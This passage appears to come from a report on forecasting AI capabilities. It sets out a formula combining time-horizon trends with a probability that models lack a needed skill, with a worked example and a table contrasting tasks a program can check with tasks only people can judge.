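Past failures are most informative when they come from the strongest recent models, given enough time and the right tools. Repeated runs of one model add less information. It also helps to know what share of similar task families with no successes a year ago have some now. That share varied widely among the mathematics collections described earlier, so the comparison group needs to be chosen carefully.

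Whether a program can check success on a task affects how fast models improve and how easily developers can train a missing skill. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. It found no acceleration on a version of the WeirdML machine-learning benchmark, but had too little early data to rule it out.

Last comes a separate probability, B, that today's models lack a skill the family requires. If u is the chance that new models acquire the skill by the chosen date, and s is their expected success rate once they have it, the forecast is

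P = (1 − B + B · u) · s

Suppose each task takes people 160 hours and the current horizon is 40 hours. With a slope of 0.42, today's models should succeed 30% of the time if nothing blocks them, but they have failed all six attempts. If the initial chance of a block was 20% and the correlation between runs is 0.1, the earlier calculation for ordinary and blocked families puts B, the probability of a block after those failures, at 57%. The table gives forecasts for a year later. Where a program can check success, s is calculated from a tenfold longer horizon. Elsewhere, it is calculated from a 1.4-fold increase in the odds of success, as on job tasks. The values of u are invented.

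| | A program can check success | Only people can judge success |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without a missing skill (s) | 64% | 38% |
| Chance that new models acquire the skill (u) | 30% | 10% |
| Forecast (P) | 38% | 18% |

Extending the trend alone would have given 64%. In the first column, the answer falls from 50% if B is 30% to 28% if B is 80%, so two forecasters who agree about the time-horizon trend can still disagree widely about the family. Publishing B, u and s separately would show where they differ, and short tests of the suspected skill could then help settle the value of B before the date arrives.
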